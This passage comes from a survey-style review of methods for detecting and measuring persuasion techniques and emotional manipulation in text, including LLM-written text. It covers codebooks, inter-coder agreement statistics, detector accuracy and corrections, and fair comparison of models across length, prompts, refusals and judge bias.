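| Normative acceptability | Whether the appeal is acceptable under social and cultural norms | 1 to 5 |

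"Mill Road is killing our children" would probably score well on emotion-type fit, because some fear of traffic outside a school is reasonable. It would score badly on evidential proportionality, because four collisions with no injuries don't justify such strong fear.

The dataset has 1,176 pairs of arguments and contexts. They come from UK Parliament debates, mostly about war and migration, and from a collection of Wikipedia claims and evidence on everyday topics. Half of the arguments and half of the contexts are synthetic. To make them, language models added emotion to neutral claims and changed contexts one factor at a time, for example by replacing a United Nations report with an anonymous tweet.

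One argument in the dataset calls for an end to animal research because laboratory animals suffer agonising pain and death. Its overall score was 1 when it appeared with a passage reporting mild discomfort and a temporary loss of appetite, and 5 when it appeared with a description of a test in which researchers pump a substance into animals' stomachs until they die. Another argument says that highly autonomous AI planning systems need extra checks because they might treat humans as competitors for resources. It scored 5 when the context said that almost any AI might rationally seek more resources, and 1 when the context said that very few would. This second argument appeals only slightly to fear, so even a mild appeal can be unjustified.

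Emotional strength alone did not make an appeal seem less justified. Chen and Eger compared 893 pairs of arguments that shared a context but differed in emotional strength, and the stronger appeal had the lower overall score in only 21 per cent of them. Normative acceptability and evidential proportionality were the best predictors of the overall score. For appeals to guilt, proportionality mattered most and acceptability had no detectable effect, perhaps because such appeals need evidence that the reader is actually to blame.

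Logical support was the weakest predictor of the overall score, and appeals still averaged between 2.4 and 2.7 when the context was neutral or opposed the argument. Chen and Eger conclude that an appeal can remain partly justified without logical support. However, their instructions probably produced some of this result, because they told people to base the overall score on the other three criteria and suggested a 2 or 3 for a socially acceptable emotion in a context that strongly contradicts the argument.

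The raters often disagreed. Five people rated each pair, and Chen and Eger kept the three whose overall scores agreed best with those of the other raters. Even among these three, agreement on the overall score averaged 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At least two of the three gave the same score 76 per cent of the time, and all three did so 13 per cent of the time. If three people chose at random among five scores, those figures would be 52 and 4 per cent.

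The two language models in the study, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, also did poorly. Their overall scores had correlations of 0.31 and 0.35 with the human scores, where 1 would mean that they ranked the appeals in the same order. For normative acceptability, GPT-5.4-mini's correlation was only 0.14. Both models used automatically refined prompts without further training, so a stronger or specially trained model could do better. But the human raters' scores had an average correlation of only 0.39 with one another, so it is hard to tell how much of the error comes from the models.

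The framework also does not check the facts. Raters had to accept the context they saw and ignore outside knowledge, so a terrifying appeal would score well if that context were a fabricated report of deaths on Mill Road. To find distorting emotional appeals this way, a researcher would first have to verify the context and check that it omitted nothing important. Chen and Eger suggest adding fact-checking and a search for fuller context.

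### Emotion as a sign of manipulation

Other schemes count an emotional appeal as manipulation without testing whether the facts warrant it. In *ExTax*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a disinformation detector that uses 17 features of a text. They call five of these features (fear, anger, hope, anxiety and sadness) methods of emotional manipulation. Four language models mark whether each emotion is present, and the detector learns from their combined answers.

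This works fairly well for finding disinformation. The detector scored 0.85 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both missed and false labels, and fear and anger were more common in the disinformation than in the real news. But a feature that can help sort thousands of articles doesn't necessarily show that any particular article manipulates its readers.

The difference matters more when researchers use emotion labels to compare language models. Both emotional sentences about Mill Road would probably count as fear, even though one is accurate, while the false sentence about police data would count as having no emotion. A model that urgently warned a user about a dangerous combination of medicines would then look more manipulative than one that calmly said the combination was safe.

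### Objections to the distinction

True statements can mislead people through what they leave out. Noggle's example is a charity that supports a good cause but doesn't mention that most donations pay for overheads, including large salaries. The sentence about collisions and stopping distances in the original Mill Road argument has the same fault, even though that sentence received no technique label. It reports four collisions but leaves out that nobody was hurt, and many readers would assume that somebody was.

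A defender of the distinction can answer that the overall impression should be accurate, not just each statement. But every argument leaves something out. A surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and the order may affect how patients respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that unavoidable influence doesn't excuse deliberate misuse. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle someone to shove a rival off the train before a job interview. One workable test is whether the missing fact would change what a reasonable reader concludes, as the absence of injuries on Mill Road might well do.

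A speaker can frighten or sadden people for good reasons. Noggle describes someone who vividly recounts the suffering of starving children so that a listener will give it the moral weight it deserves. He regards this as moral persuasion, even though it works partly through feeling. Definitions of manipulation that require distortion or harm to a person's reasoning can allow for such cases, and so can Chen and Eger's framework.

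To avoid being manipulative, an emotional appeal has to be relevant to the decision as well as justified by the facts. In another of Noggle's examples, Jill has good reason to fear that her employer will lay people off. While she and her partner Jack are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds her of the lay-offs so that she will be too anxious to argue. Her fear may be entirely proportionate, but it has no bearing on which family they should visit.

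The hardest objection is that, on Noggle's 1996 theory, manipulation depends on the speaker's intention. To know whether Smith manipulated Jones into anger, we would have to know how angry Smith thought Jones should be and already was, and what effect Smith expected to have. On this theory, a racist who sincerely believes his own warnings is not manipulating anyone when he spreads racial fear, though he may be doing something worse. A text gives only indirect evidence of such beliefs, and it is unclear whether a language model has any intentions.

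El-Sayed and colleagues largely avoid the question of intent by defining manipulative outputs through their likely effect on a person's decision-making. The drawback is that a sincere but badly mistaken writer can then produce manipulative text. Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as deliberate, but they count manipulative cues in a model's replies, and they can identify these without settling what the model intends. A coder can treat a distorting emotional appeal the same way, recording only that the text inflates a fact and uses it to provoke an emotion. "Mill Road is killing our children" does both, whether a cynical campaigner, a frightened parent or a language model wrote it.

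## How are persuasion techniques coded in text, and how reliable is the coding?

Researchers start with a codebook that defines each technique, and they decide whether to label phrases, sentences or whole texts. Two or more people then label the same sample independently. If they agree well enough, the researchers use these labels to train a detector or to test an LLM judge, which labels the remaining texts. The researchers then add up the labels, so a mistake at any earlier stage affects the total.

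### The codebook and the unit

A codebook needs rules for doubtful cases as well as definitions. In a study of social media posts, Yu and colleagues told coders to judge each category separately, so one post could have several labels. They counted an attempt to make readers anxious only if it threatened the readers' own jobs, money, skills, health or future. "Your savings are about to vanish" would count under this rule, but a report that share prices had fallen would not.

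Coders usually revise a codebook after they compare their first labels, and a language model can help. Sawiński, Węcel and Księżniak (2025), in *Multilabel Classification of Persuasion Techniques with self-improving LLM agent*, showed GPT-4.1-mini the texts it had mislabelled and asked it to improve the definitions of 25 techniques. The model made 1,038 suggestions, half of them about repetition, slogans and name calling. Merging the suggestions into the definitions tripled their length and improved the scores of every model tested except one. However, a definition revised this way may fit the habits of one group of annotators, and a mistaken human label can make it less accurate.

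A technique's rate is the share of text units that contain it, so its meaning depends on the unit chosen. The Mill Road argument has four sentences and one exaggeration, "death trap". Its exaggeration rate is 25 per cent if the unit is a sentence and 100 per cent if the unit is the whole reply. The whole-reply rate would be the same if the reply contained ten exaggerations.

A large unit of text also forces coders to choose between techniques if the scheme allows only one label. Sahitaj and colleagues asked people to give each of 355 tweets the single most important of 14 labels. When a language model later searched the full set of tweets for passages that used a technique, it marked two or more passages in 93 per cent of the tweets where it found any. Some schemes avoid the choice by labelling at several levels. *ProBel* (2026) has separate tasks for whole texts and for passages, and it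 groups its 23 techniques into six categories because many are rare.

### Do two coders agree?

The percentage of items on which coders agree is misleading when a technique is rare, because two people who mark almost nothing will agree almost everywhere. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the coders agree. The chance level, p_e, is the share on which they would agree if each coder marked the same number of items as they actually did but picked them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

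Suppose that two coders look for exaggeration in 100 sentences.

| | B marks it | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A marks it** | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| **A does not** | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| **Total** | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 90 of the 100 sentences, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.90. Each coder marks 15 per cent of the sentences. By chance, both would mark 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 of them and neither would mark 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, so the expected agreement, p_e, is 0.745. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. This is a fairer summary than 90 per cent, because both coders marked only 10 of the 20 sentences that at least one of them marked.

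Now suppose that both mark the same one sentence, each marks five that the other does not, and neither marks the remaining 89. They still agree on 90 per cent of the sentences, but kappa falls to 0.11.

Agreement between coders varies widely. Yu and colleagues' two coders reached 0.78 for loaded language and 0.69 for inflated importance. *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling* (Ji, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) reports an average kappa of 0.15 among 355 college-educated people recruited online. They were trained and tested on their understanding, then rated on a five-point scale how far each argument relied on causal reasoning, evidence, emotion or morality.

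Ji and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to how fine the scale is. Merging the five points into "yes" and "no or uncertain" raised kappa to 0.32, which is still low. The coders' different backgrounds may also matter. Yu and colleagues' coders were members of the research team, so they probably shared an understanding of the categories that a written codebook doesn't fully convey.

Long lists of techniques make agreement harder still. Sahitaj and colleagues had three coders classify tweets using 14 labels. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that allows for more than two coders, was 0.12, and all three coders chose the same label for only 8 per cent of the tweets. Grouping the labels into three broad categories raised alpha only to 0.21.

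### The Propaganda Techniques Corpus

Kappa assumes that the coders are judging the same items. If they choose which phrases to label, they can also disagree about where a technique starts and ends, or whether there is one at all. This problem arose in coding the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, a set of 451 news articles that Da San Martino and colleagues published in 2019. The corpus has since become a standard source of training data, and *When Agents Persuade* (2026) uses detectors trained partly on it to score propaganda written by language models.

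Da San Martino and colleagues hired professional annotators because ordinary readers had done badly in early trials. These readers were unlikely to recognise clearly propagandistic text as propaganda when it matched their own beliefs.

Even professional annotators disagreed at first. The researchers measured agreement with gamma, a strict statistic that compares both the position and the label of each phrase and equals 1 when they match perfectly. Four annotators who tried the scheme on six articles reached only 0.31. The researchers then formed two teams, each with two annotators and a consolidator. The two annotators in each team first worked separately, and their agreement was 0.24 in one team and 0.28 in the other. When only the positions had to match, agreement was 0.30 and 0.34.

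The annotators usually disagreed because one had missed a phrase that the other had marked. Confusing one technique with another can't have been the main problem, because ignoring the labels raised agreement so little. When each pair met its consolidator to discuss every instance, they kept 5,921 (53 per cent) of the 11,122 instances that only one annotator had found. These would make up about four-fifths of the final corpus. A careful professional working alone would therefore have missed many techniques that the team later accepted.

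After these discussions, agreement between each annotator's own labels and the final version ranged from 0.39 to 0.74, or from 0.42 to 0.76 for position alone. Each annotator had helped to write the final version, so these higher figures don't show that two new annotators would agree with each other. For the 2020 competition, the organisers added 90 test articles, and at least three experts who had not done the first labelling rechecked them.

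### Detectors and LLM judges

Researchers compare a detector's labels with human labels that they treat as correct. Precision is the share of the detector's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the real cases that it finds:

precision = correct labels / all labels the detector gave

recall = correct labels / all real cases

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. In the table of 100 sentences, if we treat coder A's labels as correct and coder B as the detector, precision and recall are both 10/15, so F1 is 0.67. When a detector has to find phrases, the scoring rules often give partial credit for overlap. For example, a detector gets partial credit if it marks only "stupid" where the annotators marked "stupid and petty".

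Jose and Greenstadt tested whether general language models could find exaggeration and minimisation in the 2019 corpus. They gave early 2024 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus a definition of the technique and sometimes an example. F1 ranged from 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model and the instructions. The trained detector they used as a benchmark had scored 0.60.

*ApplicaAI at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Jurkiewicz, Borchmann and colleagues, 2020) describes that detector, which won the technique-naming part of the 2020 competition. The team trained RoBERTa, a language model suited to classifying text, on the human labels, with special markers around the phrase in question. The final system averaged the results of three such models. The competition supplied the phrases, so the system only had to name the technique in each one. The language models had to find the exaggerations in whole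 articles, so the comparison with 0.60 is probably unfair.

Two other results support this. A related system that Jurkiewicz and colleagues used to find the phrases missed 39 per cent of the exaggerations and minimisations in one set of articles and marked only 11 per cent of them exactly. Da San Martino and colleagues' detector, which had to find and name techniques, scored 0.116 on exaggeration, almost the same as the best language model.

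The 0.60 also looks high compared with the official results in *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, where the same system scored 0.34 on exaggeration in articles it had not seen. Its score for all techniques together was 0.62, largely because it did well on loaded language, the most common label. An overall score can therefore be a poor measure of how well a detector recognises exaggeration.

Results in newer tests vary widely by task. Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026), in *Unmasking Propaganda*, asked models only to list which techniques an article contains. For exaggeration, GPT-4o scored 0.68 and Gemini Flash 2.5 0.66. Over all 14 techniques, the best model given only instructions (0.64) scored about the same as the best trained detector (0.63).

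| System | Task | F1 for exaggeration or minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | Find the phrases in an article | 0.05–0.11 |
| 2019 trained detector | Find the phrases in an article | 0.116 |
| 2020 trained detector | Name the technique in a given phrase | 0.60, or 0.34 on the official test |
| GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 2.5 | Say whether an article contains it | 0.66–0.68 |

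Classifying whole articles is much easier, so the high scores for this task are less impressive. If half of the articles contained an exaggeration, a program that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67.

General models no longer clearly trail trained detectors on this corpus, but neither kind yet finds the phrases reliably. Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026), in *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, trained a Mistral model on the same corpus, and it averaged 0.235 across techniques. The best method that relied on instructions alone scored 0.233. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

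Language models given only instructions also tend to apply too many labels. With one example in its instructions, GPT-4 found 55 per cent of the exaggerations in Jose and Greenstadt's test, but only about one in 18 of its labels was correct. In Creanga and colleagues' test, asking GPT-4.1 to explain its answers raised recall from 71 to 95 per cent but cut precision from 54 to 37 per cent. Asking for an explanation may lead a model to label techniques that aren't there.

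Jose and Greenstadt suggest that some of these false alarms may be real techniques that the annotators missed, which is plausible given how often one professional missed what another saw. Finding out would require people to look again at the disputed phrases.

### A pipeline for measuring rhetorical distortion

The October 2026 study by Yu and colleagues combines a codebook, word rules and an LLM judge. They collected 13,060 posts in English and Chinese from 330 accounts on six platforms, including newsletters, YouTube and X. The accounts belong to influencers, politicians, news outlets and others. They did not collect any of the posts as language model output, but researchers could apply the same method to a chatbot's replies.

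The system first compares each post with 49 strong patterns, which are rarely neutral, and 35 weak ones, which are ambiguous. It then calculates a confidence score:

confidence = the smaller of 0.95 and (0.35 × strong matches + 0.15 × weak matches)

In the headline "CATASTROPHIC COLLAPSE—act NOW", "catastrophic" is a strong match and the capitals are a weak one, so the score is 0.50.

Next, 11 filters cancel weak matches in harmless contexts, such as "critical vulnerability" in a post about software or "never too late to learn". Strong matches always go to the LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini.

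If the score is below 0.70, the judge labels the post without seeing the matches, so that weak evidence doesn't influence it. If the score is higher, or a filter has cancelled something, the judge sees the evidence and checks it. Posts with no matches, which made up 86 per cent of the total, never reach the judge and get no labels. This saved money, but the system could not detect any distortion that the word rules missed.

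Among the 1,691 posts that matched at least one pattern, the judge removed every label from 31 per cent and changed the labels on another 31 per cent.

Yu and colleagues then calculated the percentage of each account's posts in each of five categories, and averaged the five percentages:

distortion index = (significance inflation + anxiety manufacturing + novelty claims + loaded language + temporal distortion) / 5

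Temporal distortion means urgency labels such as "BREAKING". NASA used them in 30 per cent of its tweets, and its index was 6.0. An account that frightened readers about their jobs in 30 per cent of its posts, and used no other technique on the list, would have the same index. Yu and colleagues weighted the categories equally because they had no evidence for different weights, and they recommend reporting each category separately.

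To validate the labels, two people coded 198 posts without seeing the system's output. The researchers weighted the results to represent the whole collection.

| Category | Example | Kappa between the two people | System's precision | System's recall | System's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significance inflation | "changes everything" | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Anxiety manufacturing | "you will be left behind" | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
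| Novelty claims | "nobody is talking about this" | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Loaded language | "catastrophic" | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Temporal distortion | "BREAKING" | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Significance inflation is the closest of these to exaggeration, and most of the system's labels for it were wrong. The system did best on urgency, which writers nearly always express in the same few words. The two perfect kappas are weaker evidence of reliability than they appear, because the sample contained only six novelty claims and four urgency labels.

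The score for anxiety manufacturing was close to zero because the system missed real cases and added false ones. A video title such as "Your money is about to be worth a lot less" matches none of the listed patterns, so the system never sent it to the judge. The judge itself added 89 per cent of the final anxiety labels, mostly to posts it was checking for loaded language, and people seldom agreed with these labels. Yu and colleagues treat their anxiety and novelty results as exploratory, and they repeated their main comparisons without those categories.

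The study also shows how much the choice of text unit can affect the score. X had an average index of 7.74, about ten times that of newsletters, but each unit on X combined a tweet with the five replies shown most prominently below it. When the researchers scored tweets and replies separately on the same posts, tweets averaged 2.17 and replies 7.65. Even replies cut to the length of the tweet scored 3.24. Scoring whole chatbot conversations could cause the same problem, because the user's exaggerations would raise the model's score.

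Ordinary programming mistakes caused some of the largest errors. In the first version, a pattern meant to catch words in capitals ignored case, so it matched 78 per cent of posts. Another rule kept posts with a single weak marker, such as "unprecedented", from reaching the judge. After the team corrected these and other faults, F1 for detecting any distortion rose from 0.24 to 0.52 on the posts where they could compare the two versions.

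The researchers found the faults by asking Claude, Anthropic's model, to label posts independently. But Claude's labels matched the human ones only moderately, with an F1 of about 0.60, and the researchers concluded that checks by language models had overstated the system's accuracy.

Changing the judge also changed the totals. GPT-4o kept labels on 50 per cent of the posts sent to it, and GPT-4o-mini on 66 per cent. The platforms stayed in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the rates.

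### Correcting the totals

A detector that makes mistakes can still give a useful total if researchers know how often it makes each kind. The correction is simple:

estimated real cases = flagged cases × precision / recall

For loaded language, Yu and colleagues' system had a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.38. If it flags 100 posts, about 71 contain loaded language. Those 71 are 38 per cent of the real cases, so the total is about 187 (71 / 0.38). The uncorrected count of 100 would be too low by almost half.

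The error can also go the other way. Across the 25 techniques in Sawiński and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1-mini had a precision of 0.15 and a recall of 0.78 with instructions alone. Training it on labelled examples raised precision to 0.38 but lowered recall to 0.26. At these rates, 100 labels from the model with instructions alone imply about 19 real cases, while 100 from the trained model imply about 146. The F1 scores calculated from these figures are fairly close, at 0.25 and 0.31, so F1 alone doesn't show whether a detector counts too many cases or too few.

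Precision also depends on how common the technique is. Suppose a detector finds 80 per cent of exaggerations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other sentences. In 1,000 sentences with 200 exaggerations, it flags 160 correctly and 40 wrongly, so its precision is 0.80. In 1,000 sentences with only 20 exaggerations, it flags 16 correctly and 49 wrongly, so its precision falls to 0.25. A researcher who assumed that precision was still 0.80, and also corrected for the exaggerations the detector misses, would estimate 65 exaggerations instead of 20.

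Another formula uses the false alarm rate, which is the share of sentences without the technique that the detector flags anyway:

real share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

In the second set of sentences, this gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is correct. But the formula works only if recall and the false alarm rate stay the same in the new texts, and they may not. A detector trained on angry news articles might miss most of the exaggeration in a chatbot's polite prose.

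It is therefore safest to check a sample of each kind of text. Yu and colleagues did this for replies on X, where the system's precision on loaded language was 0.92 and its recall 0.51. The system flagged loaded language in 4 per cent of tweets and 25 per cent of reply sets. Correcting each figure with its own precision and recall gives about 7 per cent and 45 per cent, so the rate for reply sets is still about six times the rate for tweets. These corrected rates are rough, because the researchers checked only 60 sets of replies, and the accuracy figures for tweets come from posts on all six platforms.

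If a detector's recall differs between two language models, comparing the number of replies it flags for each can give the wrong result. With a precision of 0.71 for both, 100 flagged replies would mean about 187 real cases at a recall of 0.38, but only about 118 at a recall of 0.60.

### When language models write the examples and the labels

Human labels are expensive, so some researchers now generate both the texts and the labels automatically. Ji and colleagues had language models debate 146 controversial topics, with instructions to use or avoid one of their four strategies. Another model checked whether each argument followed the instructions and could send it back for revision up to twice. Five copies of GPT-4o, each playing a person with a different mix of age, sex, race, education and party, then scored the 11,420 arguments.

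Ji and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a smaller model, on GPT-4o's scores. On new arguments, RoBERTa's scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.95 with GPT-4o's, but only at 0.61 to 0.73 with the average ratings of at least three people. The correlations with human ratings are a better guide to whether RoBERTa detects what people detect, because the correlations with GPT-4o show how well it copied the larger model. On real presidential debates, the correlations with human ratings were slightly lower, at 0.57 to 0.62.

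There is still a good argument for using an LLM judge. Ji and colleagues correlated individual raters' ratings with the average of the other people's, and found a correlation of 0.33 for a single person and 0.51 for a single copy of GPT-4o. The copies also agreed with each other more than people did. But copies of one model can consistently make the same mistakes, and giving them different roles doesn't make them independent.

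After their first group of coders often disagreed, Sahitaj and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3.3 mark passages in the tweets and suggest a technique for each. Human coders saw these suggestions and then chose one label for each whole tweet. Alpha for the 14 labels rose from 0.12 to 0.59, and the average time per tweet fell from 152 to 41 seconds.

Part of this gain may come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough thought. Three coders who see the same suggestions will agree more often even if the suggestions are bad. The two rounds also used different samples of tweets, and two of the three coders had practised in the first round. A stronger test would give the same tweets to coders with and without suggestions, and include some wrong suggestions to see whether the coders reject them.

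The coders had not seen the model's own choice for the whole tweet, but their majority labels also matched it, with a kappa of 0.84. This figure overstates the agreement, because when no two coders agreed (about one tweet in ten), the researchers used a randomly chosen model prediction as the human label.

The risk that a judge will miss a technique is greatest when the judge and the writer are the same model or closely related models. Suppose that a model has learned to treat "experts agree" as a neutral phrase. It will use the phrase freely in its arguments and will not flag it when judging them. The measured rate of techniques will therefore be too low, and it will stay low if the same judge labels the texts again.

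Training a small detector on the judge's labels passes on the same fault. Sahitaj and colleagues warn that political bias in a large model can persist in smaller models trained on its output. Jurkiewicz and colleagues had a milder version of the problem when they trained their detector on extra web text that it had labelled itself. The extra training helped it find phrases but, when used alone, made it slightly worse at naming the techniques, perhaps because the automatic labels contained mistakes from both steps.

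Using a judge from another developer reduces the risk but may not remove it, since models from different companies learn from much of the same text. People therefore need to label a random sample of replies from every model, including replies the judge did not flag. If they check only flagged replies, they can estimate precision but not recall, and they will miss techniques that the writing model uses routinely and the judge does not flag.

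## How can the scores of different models be compared fairly?

Suppose a detector finds 12 exaggerations in one model's arguments and 8 in another's. The first model may exaggerate more, or it may only have written more words, answered angrier questions, or used phrases that the detector happens to recognise. A comparison is fair only if it rules out these other explanations.

Researchers score models either by counting techniques or by asking a person or an LLM judge which of two texts uses more persuasive language. *When Agents Persuade* counts techniques and reports the average per article. Counts show which techniques a model uses, but they depend on the detector's accuracy. A paired judgement doesn't show which words led the judge to choose one text over the other.

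### The Persuasive-Pairs study

Pauli and colleagues used the paired method in a study released in 2024 and published in 2025. They began with texts of 75 to 300 characters that already contained some persuasion: news excerpts, clickbait headlines, posts from a Reddit debating forum, appeals for a charity, and statements from US presidential debates. GPT-4, LLaMA3 and Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B then rewrote them at about the same length. Half of the rewrites were meant to sound more persuasive and half less. In one pair, GPT-4 rewrote a plain description of Save the Children to call it a "noble" organisation "tirelessly working for global child welfare". One annotator judged the rewrite moderately more persuasive, and the other two judged it heavily more so.

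Annotators had no neutral option, so they had to label even a barely noticeable difference as marginal. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.61, far above the 0.12 that coders reached when they sorted tweets into 14 techniques. Pauli and colleagues probably raised the 0.61 by discarding and replacing the work of annotators who agreed too little with the others. Annotators agreed more about rewrites that made a text less persuasive than about rewrites that made it more persuasive.

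These human scores could not be used to rank the models, because each model had rewritten different texts and different people had judged them. Pauli and colleagues therefore trained a scoring model to predict the average human score for a pair of texts. On pairs outside its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the human scores, compared with 0.388 for a crude rule based only on the difference in length. The scoring model also did well on kinds of text absent from its training data, although it tended to underestimate the largest differences.

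Five models then rewrote the same 200 new texts under three instructions: to sound more persuasive, to sound less persuasive, or only to paraphrase. Mistral 7B, the smallest model, was worse than the other four at making the texts sound more persuasive, and those four did not differ significantly from one another. LLaMA3 toned the texts down the most when asked to make them sound less persuasive. All five models reduced persuasive language on average when asked only to paraphrase, and new human judgements confirmed this for LLaMA3. But the source texts were unusually persuasive, so almost any change might have weakened them, and the paraphrasing result may not hold for ordinary prose.

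When paraphrasing, LLaMA3 usually made a text more persuasive if its system prompt described it as "a journalist for a tabloid magazine", and less persuasive if the prompt named a scientific magazine instead. Of the right-wing politician personas, the more extreme ones produced more persuasive paraphrases, and only the centre-right one reduced persuasive language on average.

Newer models have superseded all five, so the ranking is now of historical interest. The scoring model was trained on rewrites made in April 2024, so anyone using it to rate current models should first check it against human judgements of those models.

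### Length

Longer texts have room for more techniques, so researchers usually need a rate:

technique rate = occurrences / words × 1,000

| | Exaggerations | Words | Rate per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 1,500 | 8 |
| Model B | 8 | 800 | 10 |

Model A has the higher count and model B the higher rate, so their ranking depends on which measure is used. The rate can be useful for showing how often a model exaggerates for a given length of text, and the count for showing how many exaggerations a reader meets in a whole article. *When Agents Persuade* reports average counts per article, so part of any difference between models could come from the length of their articles.

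The share of replies that contain a technique also rises with the length of the reply. If every sentence has a 10 per cent chance of containing an exaggeration, 41 per cent of five-sentence replies will contain at least one, compared with 88 per cent of twenty-sentence replies.

Even a rate depends on how researchers combine the replies. Suppose a model writes one exaggeration in a 50-word reply and five in a 950-word reply. The pooled rate, which is total exaggerations divided by total words, is 6 per 1,000 words. The average of the two replies' rates is 12.6, because the short reply has a rate of 20. The pooled rate is steadier when some replies are very short.

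Paired scores can also depend on length. When Pauli and colleagues stopped asking GPT-4 to keep to the original length, its rewrites received much higher scores for persuasiveness. The longer rewrites may have contained more persuasive language, or the scoring model may have given longer text higher scores regardless of content. Pauli and colleagues ran their benchmark without the length limit, so its results also reflect differences in how much each model wrote.

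In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) tested for a length effect in 13 newer models. They asked the models for short messages and political arguments addressed to women or to men, and used GPT-4o to compare the two versions in 19 categories, such as emotional appeal and politeness. The size of the difference did not correlate significantly with the length of a model's texts. But the test doesn't rule out an effect of length, because the correlation for arguments was 0.43 across ten models, and with so few models it needed to be about 0.65 to be significant.

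### Topic, prompt and temperature

Models may exaggerate more on some topics than on others. Two models might both write 10 exaggerations per 1,000 words about crime and 2 per 1,000 words about public parks. If crime makes up 80 per cent of one model's text and 20 per cent of the other's, and parks make up the rest, their overall rates will be 8.4 and 3.6, although they exaggerate equally on each topic. Giving every model the same questions removes this error.

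Researchers who use real messages can match them instead. Most pairs in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024) consist of two tweets with similar content that the same company account posted within 45 days of each other. One tweet in each pair received far more likes. This matching keeps the sender and subject roughly constant, but likes measure the audience's response rather than the wording, and they don't show that anyone changed their mind.

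The wording of the prompt can affect scores as much as the topic does. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) had four models write persuasive texts under four instructions, and tested whether language models could distinguish these from texts without persuasion. On English news, GPT-4.1 Mini detected persuasion in the human originals with an F1 of 0.74. Its F1 rose to 0.90 when the models wrote freely from a one-sentence summary, and fell to 0.40 when they had to make the persuasion subtle. A ranking based on one prompt may therefore change under another, especially if some models take "persuasive" to mean forceful and others tactful.

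Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, and at a higher one it picks less likely words more often. *When Agents Persuade* used 0.1 and the Persuasive-Pairs study used 0.5, so their results could differ for this reason alone. Using the same temperature for every model doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can make one model's replies vary more than another's.

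If each model writes only one reply to each prompt, luck can decide a close ranking. Several replies give a better estimate, but replies to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. Researchers should average each model's scores on a prompt before running a statistical test, or the test will count ten versions of one argument as ten independent pieces of evidence.

### Refusals

A model that refuses the most provocative requests leaves no text to score for them. Suppose two models each receive 50 mild requests and 50 provocative ones. Both average 6 exaggerations per reply to the mild requests. Model A averages 14 per reply to the provocative ones, and model B refuses them all.

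| Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the replies each model wrote | 10 | 6 |
| Average over the 50 requests that both answered | 6 | 6 |
| Average over all 100 requests, counting a refusal as zero | 10 | 3 |

Model B's style looks milder when scores are averaged over written replies, but the two models score the same on the requests that both answered. Counting refusals as zero best estimates what a person who sent all 100 requests would receive, though it would poorly predict model B's behaviour if someone found a way round the refusals.

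In the 2026 study by Pauli and colleagues, GPT-5 refused 77 per cent of the requests for political arguments, GPT-5 mini 59 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1 43 per cent. GPT-4.1 refused none. The researchers excluded the three models with high refusal rates from that comparison. They also dropped ten requests that some of the remaining models had not answered properly, several of them about gender or same-sex marriage. This allowed them to compare the ten remaining models on the same requests, but the results no longer covered the most cautious models or some of the most contentious topics.

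*When Agents Persuade* has a similar gap. GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to write propaganda, so the paper compares only three models that complied.

### Detectors and judges that favour one model

A detector can recognise one model's style more easily than another's. Modzelewski and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 Mini as a detector on English news texts that models had been told to rewrite with more intense persuasion. Its F1 score was 0.76 on its own rewrites and 0.86 on those of Gemma 3, a Google model. Both tests used the same texts without persuasion, so the scores imply that it detected about 22 per cent more of Gemma's persuasive texts than of its own.

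All four detectors, including GPT-4.1 Mini itself, did worst on GPT-4.1 Mini's rewrites. This is more likely because those rewrites were less forceful than because GPT-4.1 Mini is blind to its own style. People would have to label texts from both models to settle the question. In *When Agents Persuade*, annotators checked the detector on 200 articles by Llama 3.1 but not on articles by GPT-4o or Mistral Small 3. The comparison between the three models therefore assumes that the detector works equally well on all of them.

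LLM judges can also favour models from their own family, meaning the same developer's series. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, and each answer scored 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie.

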